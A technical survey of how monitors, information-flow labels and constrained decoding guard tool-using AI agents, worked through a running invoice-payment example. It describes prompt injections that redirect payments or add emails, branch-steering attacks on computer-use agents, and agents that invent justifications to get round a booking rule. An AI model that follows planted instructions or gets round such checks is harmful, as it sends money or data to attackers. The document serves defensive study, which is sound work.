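An agent usually chooses each call after reading the last result, so a proof about its planned calls may cover some that it never makes. According to Dantas and colleagues, checking before execution requires a complete plan, while runtime checking can handle a plan that grows as the agent works but can't verify calls that don't exist yet. Of the 38 studies they review, 15 check before execution, and most of these need a finite workflow specified in advance.

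Branches reduce the need to replan. If the invoice turns out to be for 900, the agent can keep following the corrected plan, which already covers that case. But a plan can't anticipate everything. The invoice might be in dollars, or Northwind might have sent two for the same month. In conversations, Soteria handles this by writing and verifying a new plan at every turn, which accounts for much of its overhead.

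Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, propose to check the change instead. The user first approves a root contract, which lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, limits on resources and any obligations. The agent's plan is a tree of goals below this contract. To add, replace or delegate a goal, the agent has to submit evidence that the new part stays within what the user approved. The central condition is

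```
sequences the new part allows
    ⊆  sequences its parent goal allows
       ∩  sequences the root contract still allows after the actions so far
```

The checker tests this only along the path from the changed goal up to the root. Suppose the root contract permits only one payment per invoice. If the agent finds a total of 900 and replaces the goal "pay the invoice" with "make two payments of 450", the checker rejects the change before the agent makes either payment, because the contract contains no sequence with two payments.

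The saving is smaller than it first appears, because every accepted change gives the whole plan a new revision number and invalidates all earlier evidence, even for branches the change did not touch. When the agent returns to one of those branches, the checker has to authorize its path again before the next protected action. So the system postpones most of the work and avoids it only for branches the agent never returns to. The rule is strict because an action in one branch can make an action in another unsafe.

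Zhu and Wang tested the method on 96 small cases, half of which contained a change that went beyond the contract. It prevented every forbidden state and completed all 48 harmless cases. Their exact procedure lists all possible sequences and states, so it needs a finite domain. For invoices, somebody would have to group the totals into ranges such as "up to 500" and "above 500". The user also has to approve the contract in structured form, because the method does not treat goals written in ordinary language as authorization.

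Soteria's sub-plans suggest another way to limit rechecking. The proof of a larger plan uses only each sub-plan's contract, not its steps. If the agent replaced the sub-plan for obtaining approval with one that satisfied the same contract, the proof of the payment plan would still hold, and the checker would have to verify only the replacement. If the contract itself changed, for example because a new approval procedure covered payments only up to 2,000, the checker would have to prove the payment step again. That proof would fail if the total had no limit, until the planner added another branch.

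## Judging a value by its source

When an agent changes its plan, the checker has to redo its proof, but a rule about where values come from can stay the same. For example, a company could require that the account in every payment come from its vendor register and never from an email.

Such a rule can also decide whether to allow a call before its values are known. Suppose Northwind's invoice arrives as an email attachment. Anyone who can email the company can send an attachment, so the account number in it might belong to an attacker. The monitor can therefore refuse `pay(to = inv.account, ...)` before anyone opens the attachment, whatever account number it contains.

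### Labels and how they combine

Security researchers call this approach information-flow control. It attaches labels to data that stay with the data as the agent uses it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks a value as untrusted if an attacker could have tampered with it, and as trusted otherwise. A confidentiality label lists who may read the value.

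When the agent combines two values, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. The symbol for this operation is ⊔, pronounced "join":

```
trusted  ⊔  trusted    =  trusted
trusted  ⊔  untrusted  =  untrusted
{clerk, manager, auditor}  ⊔  {manager, auditor, lawyer}  =  {manager, auditor}
```

Text from a language model normally gets the join of the labels on everything in the model's input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts it used.

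Each tool then has a limit for the decision to call it and a limit for each argument. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write x ⊑ y if the label x is no more restrictive than y. The monitor permits a call only if

```
label(call) ⊑ limit(tool)   and   label(argument) ⊑ limit(argument), for every argument
```

The label of the call covers everything the model had read when it requested the call. For Northwind, the company might choose these rules:

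| Part of the call | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Decision to call `pay` | trusted |
| `to` | trusted |
| `amount` | any source, but at most 500 without an approval |
| `memo` | Northwind is among the permitted readers |

The agent's original plan fails because `inv.account` comes from the attachment. The monitor refuses it even if the attachment contains NW-2201, the correct number. The agent has to look up the account in the register instead:

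```
inv  = get_invoice("Northwind", "2026-09")     untrusted (email attachment)
acct = vendor_account("Northwind")             trusted   (vendor register)
pay(to = acct, amount = inv.total, memo = "Northwind, September")
```

This payment passes if the total is 480. The source rule is stricter than the company's original policy, which already refused accounts outside the register. If an attacker controlled another registered supplier's account and put it on a forged Northwind invoice, the original policy would permit the payment, but the source rule would refuse it.

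### Labels for outputs that have not arrived

In Costa and colleagues' system, the label of a tool's result depends on three things:

```
label(result) = label(data the tool reads) ⊔ label(call) ⊔ labels of the arguments
```

If the company declares how much it trusts the data behind each tool, the monitor can work out the label of a pending output before it arrives, because the label doesn't depend on the output itself. Every possible value of `inv.account` then has the same label, so a policy that depends only on labels gives the same verdict for all of them, and the monitor can decide the call without waiting for the value.

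Whether a result is trusted also depends on the labels of the call's arguments. The result of `vendor_account("Northwind")` is trusted because the clerk supplied the name. The result of `vendor_account(inv.supplier)` comes from the same register but is untrusted, because whoever wrote the attachment chose which entry to look up.

*APPA* (2026) builds such declarations into its tool contracts. Each contract includes the label that the tool's result is expected to contribute, and the monitor can test a precondition against these expected labels. *SPA* (2026) goes through a whole plan in order and computes a label for every variable, much as ACE does. Soteria's provenance map could support similar rules.

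A result's label may depend on the result itself. For example, Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it. The monitor doesn't have this information until the email arrives, so until then it can assume the most restrictive label or treat the call as undecided. A tool's contract may also declare the wrong label, so the tool should attach the actual label to each result and the monitor should check the call again at dispatch.

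### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Applied to the invoice, the steps are:

1. A language model, the planner, reads the clerk's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
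2. An interpreter runs the program. It calls `get_invoice` and stores the result in a variable.
3. If the program needs a figure from free text, it asks a second model, which has no tools and has to answer in a set format. This is the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter records which variables each value was derived from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the policy to the arguments and their records. If the policy doesn't permit the call outright, the system can ask the user.

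The split between the two models comes from Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern, and CaMeL adds the program and its interpreter. The split prevents planted text from adding a call, but the text can still change what the quarantined model extracts. A sentence such as "our account number has changed" could redirect Northwind's payment. The last two steps let the interpreter trace the new number to the attachment and refuse it as a payee.

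CaMeL's program determines which calls can occur, their order, and where each argument comes from before any value exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can select one of the program's branches but can't add one. CaMeL checks the policy at the time of the call. For `to = inv.account`, it could check the source earlier, because the source is already visible in the program, but waiting lets the policy use the value as well. In Willison's example, if the user's policy already lists an address found in an email as trusted, the system sends an email to it without asking.

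The main drawback is that the planner has to anticipate everything. If the clerk asks the agent to do whatever Northwind requests in its letter, the planner can't write the program without reading the letter.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time. It protects the model's context, meaning everything the model has read so far:

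1. The context starts out trusted, because it contains only the system's instructions and the clerk's request.
2. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. If a field would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as `#get_invoice-result-0.account#`. Trusted fields stay visible.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also inspect the contents, but then the context becomes untrusted.
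4. When the model requests a call, FIDES replaces the names with the stored values and their labels, checks the policy and runs the tool if the policy permits it.

FIDES therefore determines much less in advance than CaMeL. When the model requests `pay`, FIDES can establish that no hidden text influenced the request, but it has no program showing what the agent will do next. In return, the agent can read the letter and decide what to do, although it can't make a payment afterwards without approval.

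Whether FIDES would stop a forged account number depends on the policy. In the paper's experiments, the rule for sending money checks only the label of the call, not the labels of its arguments. FIDES would therefore let the agent call `pay` with the account number hidden in the attachment, because the decision to pay was trusted. Costa and colleagues also describe the finer rule that Northwind needs. In their example, the recipient of a message must be trusted, but the text may come from the web.

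### Results and reruns

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies, after Costa and colleagues reviewed three cases that the benchmark had counted as successes. This result is less impressive than it looks, because they labelled a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, while a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

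*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints CaMeL's figures. One of 963 attacks succeeded with o4-mini-high and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy (o1) | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent, labels and policy (o1) | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
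| FIDES with policy (o1) | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |
| CaMeL (o4-mini-high) | 81.4 | 74.3 | 62.5 | 68.6 |
| CaMeL (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 53.8 | 1.4 | 52.8 | 48.6 |

The first three rows can be compared directly with one another, but not with the CaMeL rows, which use different models and whose percentages appear to come from runs under attack. Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without a policy and 44% with one, and FIDES completed 61%. Hiding untrusted text thus recovered less than half of the 40 points lost to the policy. Compared with the ordinary agent without a policy, FIDES's completion rate dropped the most in banking, where many tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

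Later tests found that CaMeL interfered with ordinary tasks more than earlier tests had shown. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and ran it on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. *Agent-Sentry* reports that CaMeL preserved 31.0% of harmless runs and blocked 99.3% of attacks on a broader collection of tests. For agents that worked with GitHub, shopping and everyday errands, CaMeL preserved no harmless runs because its planner couldn't work out the complete flow of data in advance.

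The most informative rerun is in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which switched CaMeL's policies on and off for the 21 Slack tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 |

These models failed at most a few more tasks because they planned without seeing any data, but 9 to 12 more because of the policies. Better models have therefore made this kind of planning workable, at least on these tasks, but they still can't complete a task if the policy refuses a call that the task needs.

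### Trusted data can be wrong

A label records where a value came from, so it can't reveal an error at the source. If an employee types 4800 instead of 480 into the accounting system, the amount is labeled trusted even though it is wrong. The limit of 500 would catch this mistake, but it wouldn't catch 490 typed instead of 480.

The agent can also draw a bad conclusion from trusted data. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks for a new password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the model the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions, which were untrusted. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed this because everything the model had read was trusted.

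Labels can also get lost. If a clerk copies a fraudulent account number from an email into the vendor register, `vendor_account` will return it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the same thing can happen between agents. They connected three CaMeL agents. One queried a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator instructed both. The orchestrator put a summary of the database's contents into its instruction to the notification agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user, so a command planted in the database added an email to an outside address.

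The proposed remedy is to send trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In tests across several agents, 0.0% of attacks succeeded with this remedy, compared with 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 12.9% without CaMeL. The improvement over separate CaMeL agents is small, so the successful attack on the three agents is a stronger argument for the remedy.

### Influence through a branch

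Suppose the clerk tells the agent to pay Northwind 480 now if the invoice is a final notice, and otherwise to leave it until the end of the month:

```
if inv.final_notice:
    pay(to = vendor_account("Northwind"), amount = 480, memo = "Northwind, September")
```

Every argument comes from the clerk or the register, but whoever wrote the attachment determines whether the payment happens. This is an implicit flow, in which data affects an action by controlling which branch runs, rather than by supplying an argument.

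FIDES doesn't prevent implicit flows. Its guarantee for confidential data, explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent passes along directly, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a loop that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number. Anyone who can read the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests, even though the requests contain nothing secret. Costa and colleagues consider a guarantee against all such flows too restrictive, because the agent could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects after reading anything confidential.

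Implicit flows are especially dangerous for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have a planner write branches for every situation it can anticipate, such as a cookie notice on a web page. A second model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent will click it and land on the attacker's site. The plan already includes the click, so the attacker doesn't need to add an action to it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

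A policy helps little there, because `click(x, y)` can do anything from closing a notice to deleting a file. Foerster and colleagues considered two other defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, and built attacks against both. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) instead checks the resulting web requests and MCP calls, which have named arguments. It leaves open how to protect values that never appear in such a request.

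For ordinary tool calls there is a standard remedy, which SPA uses. The monitor keeps a label for the conditions that led to the current step and adds it to the labels of the step's inputs:

```
label(step) = label(conditions leading to it) ⊔ labels of its inputs
```

The decision to pay after a final notice is then untrusted, and the monitor blocks it. For a loop, SPA adds the label of the list the loop runs over.

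This remedy also rejects some sensible plans. In the corrected payment plan that Soteria's checker would accept, the agent pays without approval only if `inv.total ≤ 500`. The total comes from the attachment, so the payment depends on an untrusted condition and fails SPA's test. It would have been better for the agent to omit the safety check and let the monitor compare the amount with the limit.

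CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks conditions. *Language-Based Agent Control* found that this mode made essentially no difference to the results on the Slack tasks. That may only mean that the policies had already blocked most of the calls strict mode would have affected.

### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

Joining labels can only make them more restrictive. If an agent reads one email from outside the company and nothing hides the email from it, the whole agent becomes untrusted and can no longer pay anyone. Costa and colleagues saw this effect in their test, where the ordinary agent with labels fell from 87.6% to 17.1% success on the Slack tasks. Confidentiality labels have the same problem, since a summary of ten documents may have no permitted readers even if each document has several.

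Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this label creep. They varied the size and structure of simulated agent systems and found that better design reduces the loss but can't fully prevent it. Some labels therefore have to be relaxed deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of exception. Declassification permits a specific release of confidential data, and endorsement lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

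A declared exception can be very narrow. *Agent libOS* (2026) binds each release of data to the agent, the destination, the exact content and the versions of the sources, and allows the release only once. An exception for Northwind's account number could work the same way and would lapse if the invoice changed. But the company can issue such an exception only after the number arrives. To endorse the number in advance, the company would have to trust every account number from that source, which would remove the protection.

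The user can also endorse data during the task. Kolluri and colleagues built this into PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that tells the model which labels and policies apply. In their example, an email contains ten tasks that each need a protected tool. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten tasks after one question instead of ten. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks and needed 19.2 human decisions in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed 36.8. With o3-mini and no human help, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% and FIDES 50.1%.

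These figures assume that people approve the right calls and stop the harmful ones, which Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands makes hard to believe. Asking fewer questions should help somewhat, since the testers in that experiment became less careful as prompts accumulated. But each endorsement then covers more, so if an attacker has added an eleventh task to the email, a user who skims it will approve that task along with the others. For Northwind, endorsing only the account number would be safer than endorsing the whole invoice.

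Finally, the system can limit how much untrusted data gets through. FIDES lets a quarantined model read the attachment and give an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. The answer stays untrusted, but its label also records the type. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse free text, because one bit is too little to contain an instruction to the model. *SPA* instead gives the quarantined model's answer the full label of its inputs, whatever the answer's type.

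The number of bits is a poor measure of possible damage, though. If the quarantined model picks one of 256 registered suppliers, its answer contains only 8 bits, but a planted sentence could still send the payment to the wrong supplier. Even if the model can only answer yes or no, which is a single bit, a fake final notice could trigger the payment. A yes-or-no answer works better if both answers are safe. For example, the system could compare the account on the invoice with the one in the register, pay the registered account if they match and ask the clerk if they don't. An attacker who forged the account number would then only cause the system to ask the clerk.

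Costa and colleagues left fixed answer types out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so FIDES's results there provide no evidence about how well those types work. Even where a program chooses the branch safely, an exception has to be made before the branch. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for agents with labels, has an operation for endorsing a value, but it has no effect inside a branch that untrusted data selected, because the endorsed value still gets the condition's label. For the final notice, the clerk would have to endorse the answer to "is this a final notice?" before the program reaches the branch.

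## Constraining arguments while the model writes them

A label helps little with a value the model writes itself, such as the memo, or the figure 480 when the model copies it from the invoice, because the label only reflects everything the model has read. But a system can influence such a value before it exists, which it can't do with a pending output. If the register lists every account the agent may pay, the system can prevent the model from writing any other account.

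This works only for values that the model writes out, not for a placeholder such as `inv.total`.

### Masking tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the system picks one accordingly and adds it to the text. Constrained decoding puts a filter before the pick. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes, a completion engine tests each candidate token and sets the probability of the forbidden ones to zero. This is called masking. For a text s and a candidate token t, the ideal test is:

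```
keep t    if the policy permits at least one completion of s + t
mask t    if it permits none
```

The system then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add to 1. Suppose the register contains only NW-2201 and KL-0093, and a planted instruction has made the model start writing the attacker's account, NX-7714. After `N`, only `W` passes the test, so the model can't write the attacker's account even if it gave `X` a probability of 99%.

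A grammar can enforce types and fixed lists with little compute. Conditions that involve arithmetic or several arguments need a solver, which may have to run at every token. *AGDecode* (2026) does this for C programs, using solvers to check whether a half-written program can still satisfy its safety rules. The method works, but some checks take much longer than others.

### What a half-written argument settles

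A monitor can also watch the arguments arrive without masking anything, and stop the call once no permitted completion remains. With a limit of 500, no approval and whole amounts only, it would have this to go on:

| Text so far | Amounts still permitted |
|---|---|
| `4` | 4, 40 to 49, 400 to 499 |
| `48` | 48, 480 to 489 |
| `480` | 480 |
| `50` | 50, 500 |
| `4800` | none, so refuse |

A permit has to wait until the call is complete. After `480`, the next token could be another zero. Even after the comma, `amount` could appear again, and many JSON parsers keep the later value. Waiting doesn't delay the call, because the runtime can't dispatch an incomplete call anyway.

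Whether a number can be correctly refused before the model finishes writing it depends on the notation. JSON allows exponents, so `4800e-1` is a legal way to write 480. Refusing at `4800` is therefore strictly correct only if the grammar excludes exponents.

File paths have the same problem. Suppose the agent may write only under `/tmp/`. As in Ardur's example, a path that begins with `/tmp/` can still leave the directory through `..`. A path that begins with `/home/` can also lead back into it, as in `/home/../tmp/report.csv`. If the policy permits `..`, the monitor can't tell from either beginning whether the path is allowed. If the policy forbids `..`, the monitor can refuse at `/h`, but it can't approve a path under `/tmp/` until the path ends, because `..` could still appear.

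### A permitted amount can be the wrong one

Suppose Northwind's invoice is for 900 and nobody has approved it. An ordinary monitor would refuse the payment, and the agent would find out that the payment needs approval. Under a mask, the model can't write 900. If it writes one digit per token, `9` passes because 9 and 90 are permitted amounts, and the first `0` passes too. The second `0` doesn't, so the number has to end there and the agent pays Northwind 90. The payment complies with the policy, and the company may not notice the mistake until Northwind asks for the rest.

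Part of the trouble is the way masking works. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, explain that it ignores how much permitted probability remains after each step. With some invented probabilities for the invoice of 900:

| Amount | Model's own probability | With masking | Exact, given at most 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 0.2% | 96.2% | 5% |
| 450 | 3% | 3% | 75% |
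| 480 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 20% |

The last column keeps the model's relative probabilities for the permitted amounts. The simplest way to sample exactly from this distribution is to let the model write freely and try again whenever it writes a forbidden amount, which would take 25 attempts on average here. Shihab and colleagues' method needs fewer attempts because it records which continuations are invalid, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Exact sampling wouldn't help Northwind, though, because none of the permitted amounts is correct.

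Constraints can also lead a model to write wrong values even when they permit the right ones. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only asked for a format, every entry followed it and 91.5% were correct, but when the decoder enforced the format, only 48.0% were correct. Almost all the errors were in the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

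This result comes from one small model and doesn't seem to generalize. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already well formed, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. The problem with the 900 is different because the mask removes the right answer, so even a better model can't produce it.

The constraint should therefore allow the model an alternative, such as asking for approval, though the model may not use it. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted the tool name to a fixed list, which apparently included an entry for using no tool. One small model's score on a reliability test still fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the list made it more likely to call a tool when none was appropriate. Once the model is partway through writing `"amount": 9`, it has also already chosen `pay`, so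 it would have to go back to ask for approval instead.

### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system that can do this, called Agent-C. It keeps a trace, which records each call with its arguments, its result and relevant facts about the state of the tools. The developer writes rules about the trace in a small language:

- `Forall` and `Exists` set a condition on every call to a tool, or require at least one call that meets a condition.
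- `Before` and `After` require that one call come before or after another whenever the other occurs.
- `Seq` requires that two calls occur in a given order.
- `output` refers to the result of an earlier call, and `state` looks up a current fact.

In this language, Northwind's policy might look like this:

```
Before( pay(to = a, amount = t), True,
        get_invoice(supplier = s, month = m),
        state(registered(a)) == true  &&
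        (t <= 500  ||  state(approved(a, t)) == true) )
```

The `True` makes the rule apply to every payment. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logic and checks with Z3, a widely used solver, whether some continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. So a rule that the agent must mark an invoice as paid after paying it doesn't block the payment, because the agent can still mark it later.

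For models that reveal their token probabilities, Agent-C alternates between writing and checking:

1. The model writes the tool name.
2. It writes the arguments one by one. If a value has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
3. Once all the arguments are there, Agent-C looks up the facts it needs and asks Z3 about the call.
4. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes everything back to the tool name and starts another attempt.
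5. If the attempts run out, it issues a call named `emit_error`, whose message the model reads on its next turn.

In the other algorithm, which has no backtracking, the model writes a whole call and Agent-C checks it. If the call fails the check, Agent-C sends the full prompt again.

Both of Agent-C's algorithms check a call against the policy only when the call is complete, although Kamath and colleagues describe the system as checking calls during generation. For example, an amount of 4800 passes the type check, and Agent-C rejects it only after the model has written the memo. Agent-C is therefore more like an ordinary monitor that can retry quickly than like a mask.

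An invoice for 900 requires returning to the tool name, so that the model can choose `ask_approval`. But the model can also choose `pay` again with an amount of 500. The trace doesn't include the rejected attempt, so a clerk who read the trace later would find a payment of 500 and no sign that the model had first tried 900.

The company can close this gap by adding a stricter rule, `state(total_due(s, m)) == t`. Then 900 fails because it lacks approval, and every other amount fails because it doesn't match the invoice. The agent can only ask for approval, do something else or run into the error.

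Agent-C's refund example uses such a rule. A customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account, and the rule compares the requested payment method with the one on record. The agent refuses and passes the case to a human.

The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it without breaking the policy. The table gives the success rate without a guard, followed by the rate with Agent-C:

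| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% → 42.1% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% → 53.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

The weaker models gained a lot, and the stronger ones gained a few points. AgentSpec did better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, reaching 38.7%. In 17 further retail tasks, the customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in 29.4% of them without a guard and in none with Agent-C. Conformance was 100% in every test, but as with Soteria, this probably shows little more than that the monitor enforces its own rules.

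### MENTOR

Agent-C leaves it to the model to find a permitted call. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, also tell the agent what to do next. Before any task begins, a group of language models translates a company's written manual into formal rules. Rules about order use linear temporal logic, which has operators such as G ("always"), O ("now or earlier") and F ("eventually"). For an invoice v:

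```
G( pay(v) → O get_invoice(v) )     no payment before the invoice
F  paid(v)                         the agent pays it in the end
```

MENTOR compiles these rules into a game on a graph. The agent chooses a call, and then the environment determines the outcome, such as whether a payment fails. Each position in the graph records which requirements are still open. MENTOR uses the graph to compute which calls make progress and which are unsafe. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable. At the start of the Northwind task, `pay` is unsafe, `get_invoice` makes progress, and ending the task is unsafe because the invoice is unpaid. The agent may choose any safe call, including one that makes no progress.

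Z3 handles rules about arguments, such as the limit of 500, but free text remains difficult. If the manager replies "fine by me", MENTOR uses another language model, the labeler, to turn this into "approved". The verdict therefore depends on the labeler's accuracy. In one test with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, an agent using Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks. With five open models that had no special training for labeling, the figure was between 2% and 7%. With a small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it was 68%.

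MENTOR can act on its checks in two ways. Its prompt shield blocks the call and sends back the rule it broke and a concrete call to make instead. This is more specific than a residual, which only gives the agent a condition. Its token shield also masks the names of unsafe tools and any argument values it has found to be forbidden, and raises the probability of tokens that lead to progress. It adds 0.5 to such a token's probability, then 1 if the agent hasn't made the call by the next step, and so on, rescaling the probabilities each time. A token at 1% would go to 0.51/1.5 = 34%, and then to 1.01/2 = 50.5%. Because the token shield treats each argument separately, forbidden combinations can still occur, so MENTOR checks the finished call as well.

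The suggested calls raise the problem of the 900 again. In one test, a user asks for business class on a 90-minute flight, which the manual allows only for an urgent need. Agents without a guard often invented such a need. AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and 5 runs ended without a booking. MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. The benchmark counts this as correct, though a real traveler might have wanted to know about the rule before the agent booked anything.

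If MENTOR repaired the payment to Northwind this way, the solver could return any amount up to 500, since any such amount satisfies the rule. MENTOR also keeps the agent from ending the task while the invoice is unpaid, which pushes the agent toward a wrong payment more than a monitor that only refuses would.

The company can also fix this in the rules, because MENTOR's argument rules can refer to earlier results. If the amount must equal the total of the invoice the agent fetched, the agent can't repair the call by choosing another amount and needs to ask for approval. The rule requiring payment must then also accept a refusal, as in `F( paid(v) or refused(v) )`. Otherwise, if the manager refused, MENTOR would not let the agent finish until it had made a set number of calls.

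Anand and colleagues have good evidence that such rules are needed. In a patient registration task from a benchmark called SOP-Bench, the agent looks up facts such as the patient's insurance status and passes them to a registration tool. The benchmark doesn't check whether the agent passed on the right values. When Qwen3 ran without a shield, the registration didn't match the lookups in 68% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes. With the prompt shield, which had a rule against this, the registration matched the lookups in all of the runs scored as successes.

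The main evaluation measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five runs. On four domains from MANTRA, a benchmark by the same group, the prompt shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 62% to 77%, 49% to 63%, 21% to 40% and 34% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 3 to 14 percentage points.

### Models that hide their probabilities

Masking requires the probability of every possible next token, which many companies that host models don't provide. Their customers have to check whole calls instead and ask the model again when a call fails. Kamath and colleagues ran Agent-C both ways with Qwen3-8B. Conformance was 100% either way, but without backtracking the agent completed 36.5% of the retail tasks instead of 42.1%, and wrote 600 tokens per turn instead of 359.

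In MENTOR's tests, masking was often the worse option even where it was available. On tasks from a bank, again counting only those that the agent completed in all five runs, the results were:

| Agent | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Masking helped Llama 3.1 on the MANTRA tasks, where it often ignored the prompt shield's advice. In one task, the agent had to check the food inventory before feeding a patient. With the prompt shield, it repeated the blocked call despite the advice and never checked the inventory. The token shield prevented it from writing the blocked call, and it completed the task. So masking seems most useful for agents that are too weak to follow advice, but developers have to reimplement it for each model's tokens and call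 format.

Some providers enforce a developer's schema on their own servers, which gives customers a simple form of masking. Northwind's customer could list the registered accounts as the only allowed values for `to`. The model could then never write a planted account number into a payment, although it could still pick the wrong supplier. For `amount`, it is better to let the model write 900 and have the monitor refuse it.

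## Letting the call run and withholding or undoing its effects

A monitor can also accept a payment of 900 but hold the money until somebody approves the payment. This also works when the amount is still unknown. The runtime stores the agent's payment request, and the agent does other work until the invoice arrives and the monitor can decide. If the company can reverse the payment, the monitor can decide after the money has left.

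### Stopping an agent and holding back its actions

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined monitors that watch a program's steps and can only stop the program. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Once a run has broken such a rule, nothing that follows can repair it:

```
x breaks the rule   ⇒   every run that begins with x breaks the rule
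```

The limit of 500 is a safety property, because once the agent has made an unapproved payment of 900, no later step can make the run comply. But suppose the company also requires the agent to record every payment in its books. The run breaks this rule right after `pay`, until the agent calls `record`. A monitor that can only stop the agent must either permit `pay` and risk that the agent never records the payment, or stop the agent and risk blocking a run that would have followed the rule.

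*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) also lets the monitor suppress and insert actions. The monitor can then suppress the payment until the agent requests `record`, insert the payment at that point, and let `record` run after it. If the agent never requests `record`, the payment is never made. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same researchers, extends the theory to programs that may run forever and proves that these monitors can enforce strictly more than safety properties.

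Under Ligatti and colleagues' definition of enforcement, a monitor's output must obey the rule, and a run that already obeyed the rule must keep its meaning. Delaying an action can violate the second requirement. They prove that if the monitor must pass on each valid action before the program produces the next one, being able to suppress and insert actions doesn't let it enforce anything beyond safety properties, at least for a program that could take its actions in any order. They expect this constraint to be usual for interactive programs, which need an action to return a value before they continue.

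An ordinary agent may need the result of one call before it can make the next. If `pay` returns a bank reference that the agent has to enter in the books with `record`, the agent can't complete `record` until the payment has gone out, so the monitor can't wait to see `record` before releasing the payment. Holding actions back therefore assumes that the agent can continue without their real results.

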